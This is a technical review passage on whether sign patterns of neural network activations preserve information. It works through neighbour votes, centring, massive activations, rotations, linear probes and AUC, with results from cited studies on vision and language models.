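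All 540 models were large for their tasks. The group also varied width and depth in 353 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with SiLU, with one training run per combination, to see when the match fails. The gap was substantial in shallow or narrow networks and fell below 0.03 (three percentage points) once a network was both wide and deep enough. Reducing activations to signs therefore gives a high score only in certain trained networks.

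Göring and colleagues found that the number of neighbours, k, made little difference. They tested three feedforward networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, using 20,000 training images as the reference set and 5,000 test images.

| Width and depth | Accuracy of network | Vote, k = 1 | Vote, k = 5 | Vote, k = 20 | Gap at k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 8 layers | 0.817 | 0.799 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.008 |
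| 1,024, 8 layers | 0.826 | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.048 |
| 1,024, 10 layers | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.005 |

Changing k changed the vote's accuracy by about one percentage point at most. The differences between networks are larger and less regular. At eight layers, the wider network has a gap six times as large as the narrower one's, which does not fit the group's report that the gap decreases steadily with width on CIFAR-10. The group places this network near the transition between large and small gaps. Sampling of test images is unlikely to explain the result, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.006, but a second training run might give a different gap.

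The signs preserved class structure that was more complicated than one tight cluster per class. If the last layer had collapsed each class to nearly a single point, almost any reduction would have preserved the labels. Göring and colleagues tested for this collapse on SVHN by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean activation vector. This reached at most about 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the full networks. In most of the networks, the variation within classes also exceeded the variation between them.

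Nalagatla and colleagues ran a simpler version with a single nearest neighbour and three transformers, each with 768 coordinates. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, classified images as animal or non-animal with 93.0% accuracy. ViT-Base, which has the same architecture but was trained with labels, reached 96.0%. AST, an audio model, classified recordings into five broad categories with 97.0% accuracy. Chance was 60.2% for the image task and 20% for the audio task, so accuracy was about 82% of the way from chance to a perfect score for DINOv2, 90% for ViT-Base and 96% for AST.

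These scores show that the signs contain the category, but not how much information was lost. To measure that, the researchers would need to repeat the retrieval with full activation vectors and compare the results. The sign gap uses the network itself as a baseline, but it combines the effects of removing the magnitudes and replacing the output layer with a neighbour vote. Access to labelled training images could help the vote while the missing magnitudes hurt it, and the two effects could cancel.

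Hamming neighbours in language models are harder to summarise as a class. Nalagatla and colleagues compared the sign patterns of individual tokens after subtracting each coordinate's mean over the vocabulary. The neighbours of "France" included Paris and Rome, Spain and Germany, and various French words. These are related to France in different ways, which the similarity score does not distinguish.

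The same group also took the signs of a model's state as it processed a prompt and compared them with the stored patterns of single tokens. In Mistral 7B, after the prompt "the capital of France is", the nearest tokens 12% of the way through the layers were "capital", "city" and "currency". London, Madrid and Paris appeared at 38%, and Paris dominated only from about 75%. Across eight models, choosing the answer from a fixed list by the number of matching signs was right for 67% to 80% of factual prompts, while the models themselves answered 95% to 100% correctly. Part of the gap may arise because the method compares a state in context with tokens processed in isolation.

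### Equal error rates and agreement

Two classifiers with the same error rate can disagree on many inputs. Suppose each is wrong on 20 of 100 images. They always agree if they make the same mistakes on the same images, but they disagree on 40 images if their mistakes fall on different ones. In general, the rate of disagreement lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum.

The sign gap only loosely limits how often the network and the neighbour vote disagree. The ten-layer network in the table has an error rate of 17.0%, and the vote at k = 20 has an error rate of 17.5%. With this gap of half a percentage point, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0.5% to 34.5% of the test images. Göring and colleagues also measured disagreement input by input, but for another classifier that keeps the network's output weights, so their result does not narrow this range.

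Even complete agreement on labels would not show that the signs preserve most of the information in the activation vector. A label for one of ten equally common classes carries log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and an animal-or-not label carries at most one bit. If every dog produced one sign pattern and every cat another, a vote among neighbours would separate them perfectly, but the signs would contain no information about breed, colour or pose.

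A vote can also succeed when most signs are close to noise. If patterns have 1,000 independent signs, and inputs from the same class differ on 45% of them while inputs from different classes differ on 50%, the expected distances are 450 and 500 signs. The standard deviation is about 16, so the two groups are about three standard deviations apart. A Hamming similarity of 0.55, barely above chance, can therefore be enough to identify the class.

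Göring and colleagues measured this class structure with a score they call purity, the share of an image's nearest training neighbours that have the same label. Across feedforward networks trained on SVHN, purity at k = 5 and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83. They then added a training penalty that pushed the patterns of same-class images apart. In a SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons, purity fell to 0.34 and test accuracy to about 40%, while training accuracy stayed above 97%. This suggests that shared signs matter for generalisation. However, the penalty acted on smooth approximations of the signs, and Göring and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed other properties too.

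### Correlating distances

A more demanding test ignores labels and checks whether the reduction preserves the order of distances between inputs. A researcher samples many pairs of inputs, measures each distance before and after the reduction, and calculates the rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation between cosine and Hamming similarity depends on which pairs of vectors are sampled. For pairs of unrelated Gaussian vectors, the Pearson correlation is about 2/π, or 0.64, and adding coordinates doesn't raise it. More coordinates make the Hamming estimate more precise, but they also bring the angles closer to 90 degrees, so the differences to detect are smaller. A sample that includes both close and distant pairs can produce a much higher correlation from the same reduction to signs.

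Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, applied this test to binary codes for text. They used a language model's embeddings of 127,600 news items, each a vector of 1,024 numbers representing a whole document. Their encoder learned to compress each vector to 16 bits from which a decoder could partly reconstruct it. These bits are outputs of a trained encoder, not the signs of existing coordinates, and are far fewer than in the sign patterns above. The results show how the measures can diverge, but they don't predict the scores of a sign pattern with thousands of coordinates.

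Over 100,000 pairs of documents, the rank correlation between Euclidean distance in the embeddings and Hamming distance in the codes was 0.33. It was 0.49 with cosine distance for both embeddings and codes. The learned bits are 0 or 1, so the cosine between two codes also depends on how many bits are active in each. The two correlations would be closer for sign patterns, because cosine and Hamming distance always rank pairs of sign patterns in the same order.

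The codes preserved close neighbours better than the overall order. About 32% of documents had the same 16-bit code as their nearest neighbour in the embeddings, compared with 0.15% for a randomly chosen document. Exact matches are a poor way to compare codes of different lengths because longer codes separate more documents. With 32 bits, about half of them active, the share for nearest neighbours fell to 9%, while the share for random documents fell proportionally much more, to 0.0014%.

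The codes preserved topic labels best. A linear classifier identified a document's topic with 85.6% accuracy from the 16-bit codes and 91.1% from the full embeddings, averaged over the four topics. The same codes explained only 16% of the embeddings' variance. In the 32-bit codes, Iacus and Qi found that increasing the number of active bits improved the reconstruction but made the topics harder to predict.

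## How the zero point, the axes and outlier coordinates change the scores

Before taking signs, an analyst has to choose the zero point, the axes, and how to treat a few coordinates with extremely large values. Each choice can turn a very poor score into a nearly perfect one, or the reverse, without any change in the network.

### Signs measured from ordinary zero

Suppose a coordinate is positive on 95% of inputs. Two randomly chosen inputs have the same sign there with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, compared with 0.5 for a balanced coordinate. If half of a layer's coordinates are this lopsided and the rest are balanced, unrelated inputs have an expected Hamming similarity of 0.70. Under the Gaussian rule, that would imply an angle of 54 degrees instead of 90. A sign that is positive 95% of the time also has only 0.29 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for a balanced sign.

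A badly placed zero can also make the relative squared error misleadingly low. A Gaussian coordinate with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 is positive on practically every input, so a copy with one scale factor per coordinate and sign gives it the value 4 practically every time. The mean squared error is 1 and the mean square of the coordinate is 17, so the relative squared error is only 0.06, although the copy captures none of the variation between inputs. Taking signs around the mean, then adding the mean back, lowers the relative error to 0.02 and captures 64% of the variance. When coordinates have large means, dividing the error by the variance is more informative than dividing it by the squared length.

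Nalagatla and colleagues used zero as the threshold for signs when they had labelled examples of a concept. Their method compares how often a coordinate is positive for the concept's tokens and for the rest of the vocabulary, so a general tendency to be positive cancels out. Searching for neighbours without labels involves no such comparison, so they subtracted each coordinate's vocabulary mean before taking signs. This left 95% of the signs unchanged on nearly balanced coordinates and mainly changed signs on lopsided ones. When almost every token has the same sign on a coordinate, that sign raises all similarities together and hardly affects their ranking. Centring makes the variation in that coordinate visible in the signs.

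### Two means for the same model

Centring also requires a choice of mean. Nalagatla and colleagues centred Gemma 3-4B's activations on the vocabulary mean, which comes from single tokens, and on the running-text mean. The resulting signs differed on 48.5% of coordinates, almost as many as for two unrelated patterns. They attribute this to the offsets of single-token states, which are about four times as large as those of tokens in context.

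They measured the effect of this choice in a comparison with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Their own dictionary consisted of 16,000 sign patterns derived from the model's output weights and needed no training. The comparison used sparse probing, which tests how well a few dictionary features can identify a document's class, such as its news topic. For each class, they selected the k features whose average activation best separated training documents in the class from the others, fitted a linear classifier to those features, and measured its accuracy on new documents.

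The table gives the sign dictionary's accuracy minus the autoencoder's, averaged over two datasets and three random splits. The columns differ only in the mean subtracted before taking signs.

| Features used (k) | Vocabulary mean | Running-text mean | Mean over Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.059 | −0.018 | −0.014 |
| 5 | −0.021 | +0.003 | +0.004 |
| 20 | −0.004 | +0.004 | +0.003 |
| 50 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.004 |

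At k = 1, changing the mean removed more than two thirds of the gap. The Wikipedia text didn't overlap with the test documents, so the improvement didn't come from using them in advance. Nalagatla and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9995 between running-text means from unrelated corpora, but a few very large coordinates could produce that by themselves. The close match between the last two columns is better evidence that the choice of text matters little.

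### One very large coordinate

Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to +1 or −1. The magnitudes sum to 5,095, so the best scale factor is 1.24, and the root-mean-square magnitude is 15.66. The cosine between the vector and its signs is 1.24 / 15.66 = 0.08, and the relative squared error is 0.99, even though the signs reproduce the other 4,095 coordinates exactly, up to a common scale. Storing the outlier separately as an ordinary number would reduce the error to zero.

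A separate scale factor for each coordinate and sign also solves the problem if the outlier is 1,000 on every input, but it works much less well if the outlier is rare. Suppose the coordinate is 1,000 on one token in a hundred and 1 on the others. Its mean magnitude is about 11, so the copy still has an error of 0.97 on the token with the outlier. On each of the other tokens, replacing 1 with 11 adds 0.02 to the error.

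Rare outliers also make the two ways of averaging the error give different results. With one scale factor per vector, 99 of those hundred tokens have an error of 0 and one has an error of 0.99, so the mean relative error is 0.01. The pooled error is 0.71, because that one token accounts for 71% of the total squared length.

Language models produce such coordinates, which researchers call massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 recent models on the same 5,000 texts. By a common criterion, a coordinate is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same vector. They report that 20 of the models meet this criterion, although the peaks and medians they list for two of those 20 give ratios below 1,000. The largest value was in the residual stream in 22 of the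 models.

| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 |
| Gemma3-4B-it | 245,760 | 86.5 | 2,840 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |

If the peak in Qwen3-32B were the vector's only outlier and its other 5,119 coordinates were Gaussian, the cosine between the vector and its signs would be about 0.04. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in image models as well, both in vision transformers and in ResNet18, a residual network.

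Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found these outliers in a few coordinates, on a few tokens and only in intermediate layers. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, and late blocks cancel them. The affected tokens are mostly the first token and delimiters such as full stops. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Scores for the same model can therefore differ greatly depending on the layer and on whether the analyst includes the first token.

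This may explain another result of Nalagatla and colleagues. They fed each vocabulary token to the model after a beginning-of-text marker, which put the token in second position. Without the marker, the number of concepts they could detect in Gemma 3-4B fell from 175 to 137, with a pronounced dip in the middle layers. They attribute the loss to an unfamiliar input format. But without the marker every token is in first position, and massive activations occur in the middle layers.

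The size of the outliers also depends on the network's design. Sun and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in how they normalise vectors. The largest value was 3,818 in the standard design, 520 with an extra normalisation step after each block, and 153 with a bounded function applied to each coordinate in place of normalisation. All three models predicted text about equally well. A higher cosine in one family of models than in another may therefore reflect the normalisation design rather than a greater role for signs.

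*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that could accompany a cosine score. It is the share of a vector's squared length that comes from coordinates whose median magnitude is more than ten times the overall median. If the outlier in the 4,096-coordinate example is present on every input, the share is 99.6%. Because the measure selects coordinates by their medians, it misses a coordinate that is very large only on the first token.

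### What normalisation does to the original and the copy

In most current language models, each block normalises the residual stream before reading it. The usual operation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, so the root-mean-square magnitude becomes 1. Applied to the 4,096-coordinate example and its sign-only copy, it gives very different vectors:

| Vector after RMSNorm | Outlier coordinate | Magnitude of every other coordinate |
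|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| Sign-only copy | 1 | 1 |

The normalisation removes the copy's scale factor, so the factor has no effect. The ordinary coordinates are now about 16 times as large in the copy as in the original, and the outlier is 1/64 as large. The cosine is still 0.08, but the two vectors have the same length, so the relative squared error rises to 2 − 2 × 0.08 = 1.84.

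For these tokens, the low cosine correctly indicates that reducing the vector to signs loses important information. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation turns the vectors of different outlier tokens into nearly the same vector, because the few large coordinates keep almost fixed proportions. The network can use this vector as a constant, and many attention heads attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant. Two tokens that share the outlier of 1,000 but have unrelated signs elsewhere have a cosine of 0.996, but their signs agree on only half of the coordinates. Reducing them to signs therefore makes them look unrelated, even though the next block would treat them as almost identical.

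RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which can change the cosine again. If the gain is 0.01 for the outlier and 1 for every other coordinate, the cosine between the normalised original and the normalised copy rises from 0.08 to 0.99, even though the ordinary coordinates in the copy are still about 16 times too large. But the gains may not shrink the outliers. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier research that found outlier coordinates together with unusually large normalisation gains. Measuring the cosine after the gains, where the vector enters the next block, accounts for their actual effect.

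### Rotating the axes

A rotation multiplies every activation vector by the same orthogonal matrix. This preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but their signs change because signs depend on the axes. One rotation turns the running example (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5) into (1, 2.5, 1, 1.5). Both vectors have a squared length of 10.5, but the cosine between the vector and its signs rises from 0.77 to 0.93, and the error falls from 0.40 to 0.14.

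A random rotation in thousands of dimensions moves the cosine towards the Gaussian value of 0.80, so it raises the cosine for a vector with outliers and lowers it for a vector whose coordinates had nearly equal magnitudes.

RaBitQ, a method for searching large collections of vectors, relies on this effect. *Practical and Asymptotically Optimal Quantization of High-Dimensional Vectors in Euclidean Space* (Gao, Gou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method subtracts a central vector, such as the mean of the collection, scales the result to length 1, and keeps the signs along randomly rotated axes. The cosine stays close to 0.80 whatever the data, which allows a guarantee on the error of every estimated inner product. *RaBitQCache* (2026) applies the same idea to the keys and values that a language model stores during long texts. Chen and colleagues list QuaRot, SpinQuant and DuQuant among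 the methods that use rotations to remove outliers before compressing a language model.

Rotation can improve the error score without making the signs preserve more information about individual coordinates. For a vector of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates, the typical error of an inner product estimated from rotated signs is about 0.75/√4,095, or 0.012. Ann and colleagues show that this expected error does not depend on the vector. In the vector with the outlier of 1,000, an ordinary coordinate is only about 0.001 of the total length, so the typical error is 12 times the value being estimated. The estimate has the correct sign about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

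| Preparation of the example | Cosine | Relative squared error | Signs of ordinary coordinates recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Random rotation | 0.80 | 0.36 | 53% |
| Centring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Centring and random rotation | 0.80 | 0.36 | 91% |

The last two rows assume that the outlier is 1,000 on every input and that the other coordinates average zero. The errors in these rows are relative to the centred vector. Centring removes the outlier, which makes each ordinary coordinate about 0.016 of the remaining length, so most of their signs survive the rotation. The rotated rows have the same cosine and error with and without centring, although the uncentred code has lost nearly all the information about individual coordinates and the centred code has kept most of it.

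### Rotation tested on embeddings

The experiment closest to testing sign patterns under rotation used embeddings, the vectors that an encoder outputs for whole texts or images. In *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, Xiao and Cao (2026) took a query, its true nearest neighbour and 31 other nearby vectors. They tested a one-bit code, which keeps only signs, and a two-bit code, which also records whether each magnitude is large. They counted how often each code failed to rank the true neighbour ahead of another candidate.

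| Vectors and code | Errors on the original axes | Errors after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere text embeddings, one bit | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Cohere text embeddings, two bits | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| GIST image descriptors, one bit | 100% | 14.8% |
| GIST image descriptors, two bits | 35.8% | 9.3% |

GIST descriptors are numerical summaries of images computed by a fixed procedure, and almost every coordinate has the same sign for every image. Xiao and Cao measure this with sign entropy, the entropy of each coordinate's sign averaged over all coordinates. For GIST it is 0.0004 bits out of a possible 1. Nearly all the one-bit codes are therefore identical, and the test counts a tie as an error. Rotation makes the codes usable because the signs then vary between images.

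Rotating the Cohere embeddings made the estimated distances more accurate but made comparisons between them less reliable. With two-bit codes, the rank correlation between exact and estimated distances rose from 0.75 to 0.91, while errors in picking the nearest neighbour rose by half. On the original axes, compressing the vectors tends to shift all of a query's distances in the same direction, so much of the error cancels when two distances are compared. Rotation reduced the correlation between the two distances' errors from 0.87 to 0.44. Xiao and Cao caution that this only partly explains the result, because the average bias of the errors and the closeness of each comparison also matter.

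Centring may provide much of the benefit that rotation provides on lopsided data. Across 12 datasets, the further the sign entropy fell below 1, the more rotation improved the distance correlation of the two-bit codes, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In another test, averaged over four datasets including GIST, plain signs got 35.9% of comparisons wrong. A centred code without rotation, modelled on the BBQ format of the search engine Elasticsearch, got 12.8% wrong, and RaBitQ got 11.8% wrong. The centred code and RaBitQ also stored the query more precisely than plain signs did, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to centring.

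### Whether the network's own axes are special

These results concern finished embeddings. The choice of axes is a more basic problem inside a language model. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that the whole residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's function, because the neighbouring weights can absorb the rotation. The learned normalisation gains act on individual coordinates, so they must first be merged into the next weight matrix. Two language models could therefore give identical outputs on every input but have different sign patterns, cosines and Hamming similarities. This does not apply to the outputs of ReLU and similar functions, which fix the axes.

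Training seems to make some axes of the residual stream different from others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes systematic differences in their statistics. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* attributes these differences to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Massive activations, which stay in the same few coordinates, are a clear example. But an axis with unusual statistics doesn't necessarily represent a concept.

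*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like uniformly random rotations. A coordinate's index therefore means nothing outside its own training run. The result doesn't settle whether individual coordinates carry meaning within a run. Two of the reported checks, the distance of the rotation from the identity matrix and the spread of its eigenvalues, would give similar values if the copies had the same meaningful axes in a different order with some signs reversed.

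Nalagatla and colleagues argue that single coordinates carry meaning. As evidence, they ran the same concept search on untrained versions of three language models with random weights. The search found none of the 175 concepts in two of the models and 11 in the third, so the sign structure comes from training. This control does not show that the structure depends on the network's own axes, because a concept that shifts the activations along a diagonal direction also shifts many individual coordinates slightly, and a count of thousands of signs can detect the concept on almost any set of axes.

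A direct test would be to rotate the trained activations at random, take new signs and repeat the concept search. There appears to be no published test of this kind on the hidden layers of a language model. Searches for Hamming neighbours might well still work after rotation, because signs along random directions still estimate angles. The score of the best single coordinate for each concept is the most likely to fall. Nalagatla and colleagues report averages of 0.85 to 0.88 for this score on the original axes, compared with about 0.65 for random sets of tokens. A fall towards 0.65 after rotation would be good evidence that training had aligned concepts with individual coordinates.

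## Linear-probe accuracy on sign patterns

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of coordinates with a threshold, and so splits activation space along a hyperplane (*Probing the Probes*, 2025). Most probes implement the threshold as a constant, called the bias, added to the sum.

Researchers can use linear probes to test a reduction to signs in two ways. They can train a new probe on the sign patterns, which shows whether a property can still be recovered from a weighted sum of the signs. They can also apply a probe trained on the full activation vectors to the sign patterns, which shows whether that probe still predicts the property accurately.

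### New probes and existing probes

An existing probe can fail even when the signs retain all the information it uses. Suppose its weighted sum is 10 on every input with the property and 7 on every input without it, and its threshold is 8.5. For Gaussian coordinates, the least-error copy shrinks inner products to about 0.64 of their size on average, which gives 6.4 and 4.5. Both are below 8.5, so the probe never detects the property. Lowering the threshold to 5.4 restores perfect accuracy, and a new probe trained on the copies would learn that threshold. Using the larger scale factor that makes inner products unbiased would also solve the problem.

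A new probe trained on sign patterns fails when the property depends on magnitudes. The vectors a = (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and b = (1, −3, 2.5, −1.5) have the same sign pattern, so no probe on sign patterns can separate them, but a probe on the full vectors can do so by testing whether the first coordinate exceeds 2. The property can also depend on a small difference between two large coordinates. Suppose both coordinates contain the same background value, anywhere between −10 and 10, and the first is 1 higher if the property is present and 1 lower if it is absent. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the background, so a probe with weights 1 and −1 is always right. The two signs mostly show whether the background is positive, and the best classifier using only the signs is right 55% of the time.

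The choice of zero point can make a sign informative or useless, but it does not matter in the same way for a linear probe on raw activations. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that standardising activations (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) cannot change whether a linear probe with a bias can separate two classes.

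A probe can also use information in the scale factor. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could tell from a language model's internal vectors if the model was running at 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit precision. The classifier was almost always right in the middle layers. When given only each vector's length, it reached a peak accuracy of about 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. A sign-only copy with one scale factor per vector would preserve some of this length information, which plain ±1 signs remove. The classifier did as well with only the vectors' directions as with the raw vectors, but a direction still includes the relative sizes of the coordinates, so this result does not show that signs would be enough.

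Göring and colleagues come closest to running both tests on the same networks. Their neighbour vote is a new classifier applied to the signs, though not a linear one. They also applied the network's existing linear output layer to sign-only copies of the last hidden layer. In feedforward SiLU networks on CIFAR-10 that were wide and deep enough for the vote to match the network's error rate closely, the output layer gave the same answer as it did on the original activations for more than 90% of images. In SVHN networks with a single hidden layer, it did so for fewer than 35% of images at every width.

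### AUC

Many probing results use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it, with ties counting as half. If two toxic prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the toxic prompt scores higher in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

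AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. In the example above, where the weighted sums shrank from 10 and 7 to 6.4 and 4.5, accuracy fell to 50% on balanced data, but the AUC stayed at 1. This hardly matters for a new probe, but AUC alone can hide an existing probe's complete failure at the threshold it uses.

### Why probe scores saturate

A probe can combine many weakly informative signs into an accurate prediction. Suppose a property is present half the time, and each of 101 signs independently matches it 60% of the time. Each sign alone carries only 0.03 bits of information about the property. The number of matches averages 60.6 with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the 51 matches needed for a majority are about two standard deviations below the mean, and a majority vote is right about 98% of the time.

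| Number of signs | Each sign is right | Information per sign | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 60% | 0.03 bits | 75% |
| 101 | 60% | 0.03 bits | 98% |
| 1,001 | 60% | 0.03 bits | Over 99.99% |
| 2,560 | 52% | 0.001 bits | 98% |

In the last row, each sign is only slightly more accurate than chance, but the vote is as accurate as it is with 101 much better signs. The calculation assumes that the signs' errors are independent. If the errors of the 101 signs have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of correct signs rises to about 12, and the vote is right only about 80% of the time.

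The vote does not depend on the magnitudes of the coordinates. If the 101 coordinates are Gaussian, the copy has a relative squared error of about 0.36, while the vote is 98% accurate. Adding a single very large coordinate can push the error close to 1 without affecting the vote.

A probe on the sign pattern can also fail when the relative squared error is small. For example, if 101 coordinates have random signs and magnitude 1, except that one magnitude rises to 1.2 whenever a property is present, the relative squared error is at most 0.0004. The signs contain no information about the property, so a probe on them does no better than guessing.

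Probe accuracy near its ceiling can hide a loss of information. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used probes on raw activations to follow a code-writing language model through training. The probes classified whether a word such as "for" was used as Python code or only appeared in, for example, a comment. Their median accuracy was already 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint, after about 0.2% of pretraining, and was 99.9% at the end. AUC was no more informative. The probe's margin, which is the distance of a new example from the decision boundary, still changed. Its median rose from 13.8 at the first checkpoint to 16.5, then fell to 14.8 by the end. Similarly, probes on raw activations and on their signs could both reach 99.9% accuracy even if the margin is much smaller for the signs.

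Easy test data produces the same effect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on language models with reduced numerical precision reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on a synthetic benchmark. For natural text, it reports only that accuracy was at least 80%.

### Toxicity from signs and from raw activations

Nalagatla and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings with toxicity labels, to compare a classifier based on a count of activation signs with one based on raw values. In the usual form of such a count, a coordinate that is positive on 60% of toxic prompts and 40% of harmless ones adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the toxicity score when it is positive and subtracts 0.41 when it is negative. The total is a weighted sum of signs plus a constant, so the count is a linear probe on sign patterns whose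 weights come from a formula. The second classifier was an ordinary linear probe trained on the raw activations from the same labelled prompts.

| Model | Probe on raw activations | Sign count, best layer | Count minus probe | Sign count, early layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 0.91 | 0.92 | +0.01 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.89 |
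| RWKV-4-3B | 0.94 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.94 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.82 |

The scores are AUCs on test prompts, and the early layers lie 12% to 17% of the way through the model. At the best layer, the count misranks about 8% of toxic-harmless prompt pairs on average, compared with 6% for the probe. The signs therefore retain most of what the probe detects, but the count makes about a third more errors.

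This is good evidence that toxicity is easy to detect from signs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discarding magnitudes, because the two methods also set their weights differently. A probe trained on the signs would separate the two effects and might do better than the count. Applying the raw-activation probe to sign-only copies of the activations would separately test whether an existing toxicity monitor could still work after the reduction.

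On Mamba, the count did slightly better than the probe. Signs cannot contain more information than the vector they come from, but they can make it easier to extract with a linear probe. Suppose a property is present when at least two of three coordinates are positive. Adding the three signs detects it perfectly. No linear probe on the raw values can do so if the data include cases such as (10, −1, −1) and (−10, 1, 1), in any order, because the large value outweighs the other two. A small advantage for signs may also occur because the probe on raw values was poorly fitted.

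### Concept detection and the choice of negatives

The concept detectors of Nalagatla and colleagues also use signs. They score each coordinate by comparing its signs on the concept's tokens with its signs on the rest of the vocabulary. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal tokens and 20% of other tokens scores (1 + 0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.85. The detector keeps the coordinates that score at least 0.75, and a token's score is the fraction of those coordinates that have the expected sign.

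Across 175 concepts (171 for Mistral 7B), the average AUC in the residual stream was between 0.998 and 1.000 on the four main models. In a test on Gemma 3-4B that held out some of each concept's tokens when building the detectors, the average AUC was 0.995 and the median detector used 41 coordinates. These averages are less surprising given that if 41 independent signs were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

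Most of the vocabulary is easy to distinguish from any given concept. Qwen 3.5-4B's AUC is 0.9997, but its vocabulary has about 248,000 tokens, so on average about 70 tokens outside the concept rank above each token in it. Some of these may belong to the concept but be missing from the hand-made lists.

Negatives from related concepts, such as food and body parts for animals, were harder to separate and lowered the AUC to an average of 0.977, with a range of 0.92 to 1.0. On average, 2.3% of pairs were ranked wrongly, compared with at most 0.2% against the whole vocabulary. Nalagatla and colleagues report the average AUC alongside trained probes, but they don't specify whether it comes from those probes or from the sign detector, or whether the probes in that test received signs or raw values.

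The same test illustrates the ceiling problem. The group compared logistic regression, a standard linear probe, with a small neural network that could combine coordinates in more complicated ways. They counted a win for the network only if its AUC was more than 0.01 higher, but with 4,000 training examples per concept, the linear probe's average AUC was already 0.9992, just 0.0008 below the maximum. The network averaged 0.9987, which the group took as evidence that combinations of coordinates add nothing useful. On the image model DINOv2, where the linear probe scored 0.931, the network scored 0.938, removing about a tenth of the remaining error.

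Running text is harder for the sign detectors than isolated tokens, and their average AUC on it was between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model. For words with two meanings, the detector gave a higher score in the sentence with the relevant meaning in 69% to 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The word is the same in both sentences, so the detector can't succeed just by recognising it. For example, "train" matched 93% of the expected vehicle signs in a sentence about vehicles and 45% in the other sentence.

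Another detector built its sign pattern for harmful prompts from a few words about weapons and violence, without any labelled prompts. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the layers. When the harmless prompts had violent wording, such as one about killing a runaway computer process, the AUC was 0.86 to 0.95 on seven of eight models within the first 19% of the layers, and 0.79 on the eighth. Each group contained only 10 prompts, so these figures are imprecise.

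### Untrained networks and control tasks

A probe score needs a baseline, and 0.5 is often too low. In the concept search of Nalagatla and colleagues, the best single coordinate reached about 0.65 even for random sets of tokens, because it was selected from thousands. For a balanced coordinate, the score of a random set of 50 tokens varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035. The best of 2,560 coordinates will typically score 3.5 to 4 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.63.

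In the untrained networks, the best coordinate for each concept scored an average of 0.60 on Gemma 3-4B, 0.61 on Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.68 on Mistral 7B. The first two scores are no better than those for random sets of tokens. The group attributes the remaining signal, which is stronger in Mistral, to similarities between the input vectors that persist through the random layers. The trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84 in this comparison and 0.85 to 0.88 in the group's main results, so the two sets of figures may not come from identical settings, but the gap between trained and untrained networks is large with both.

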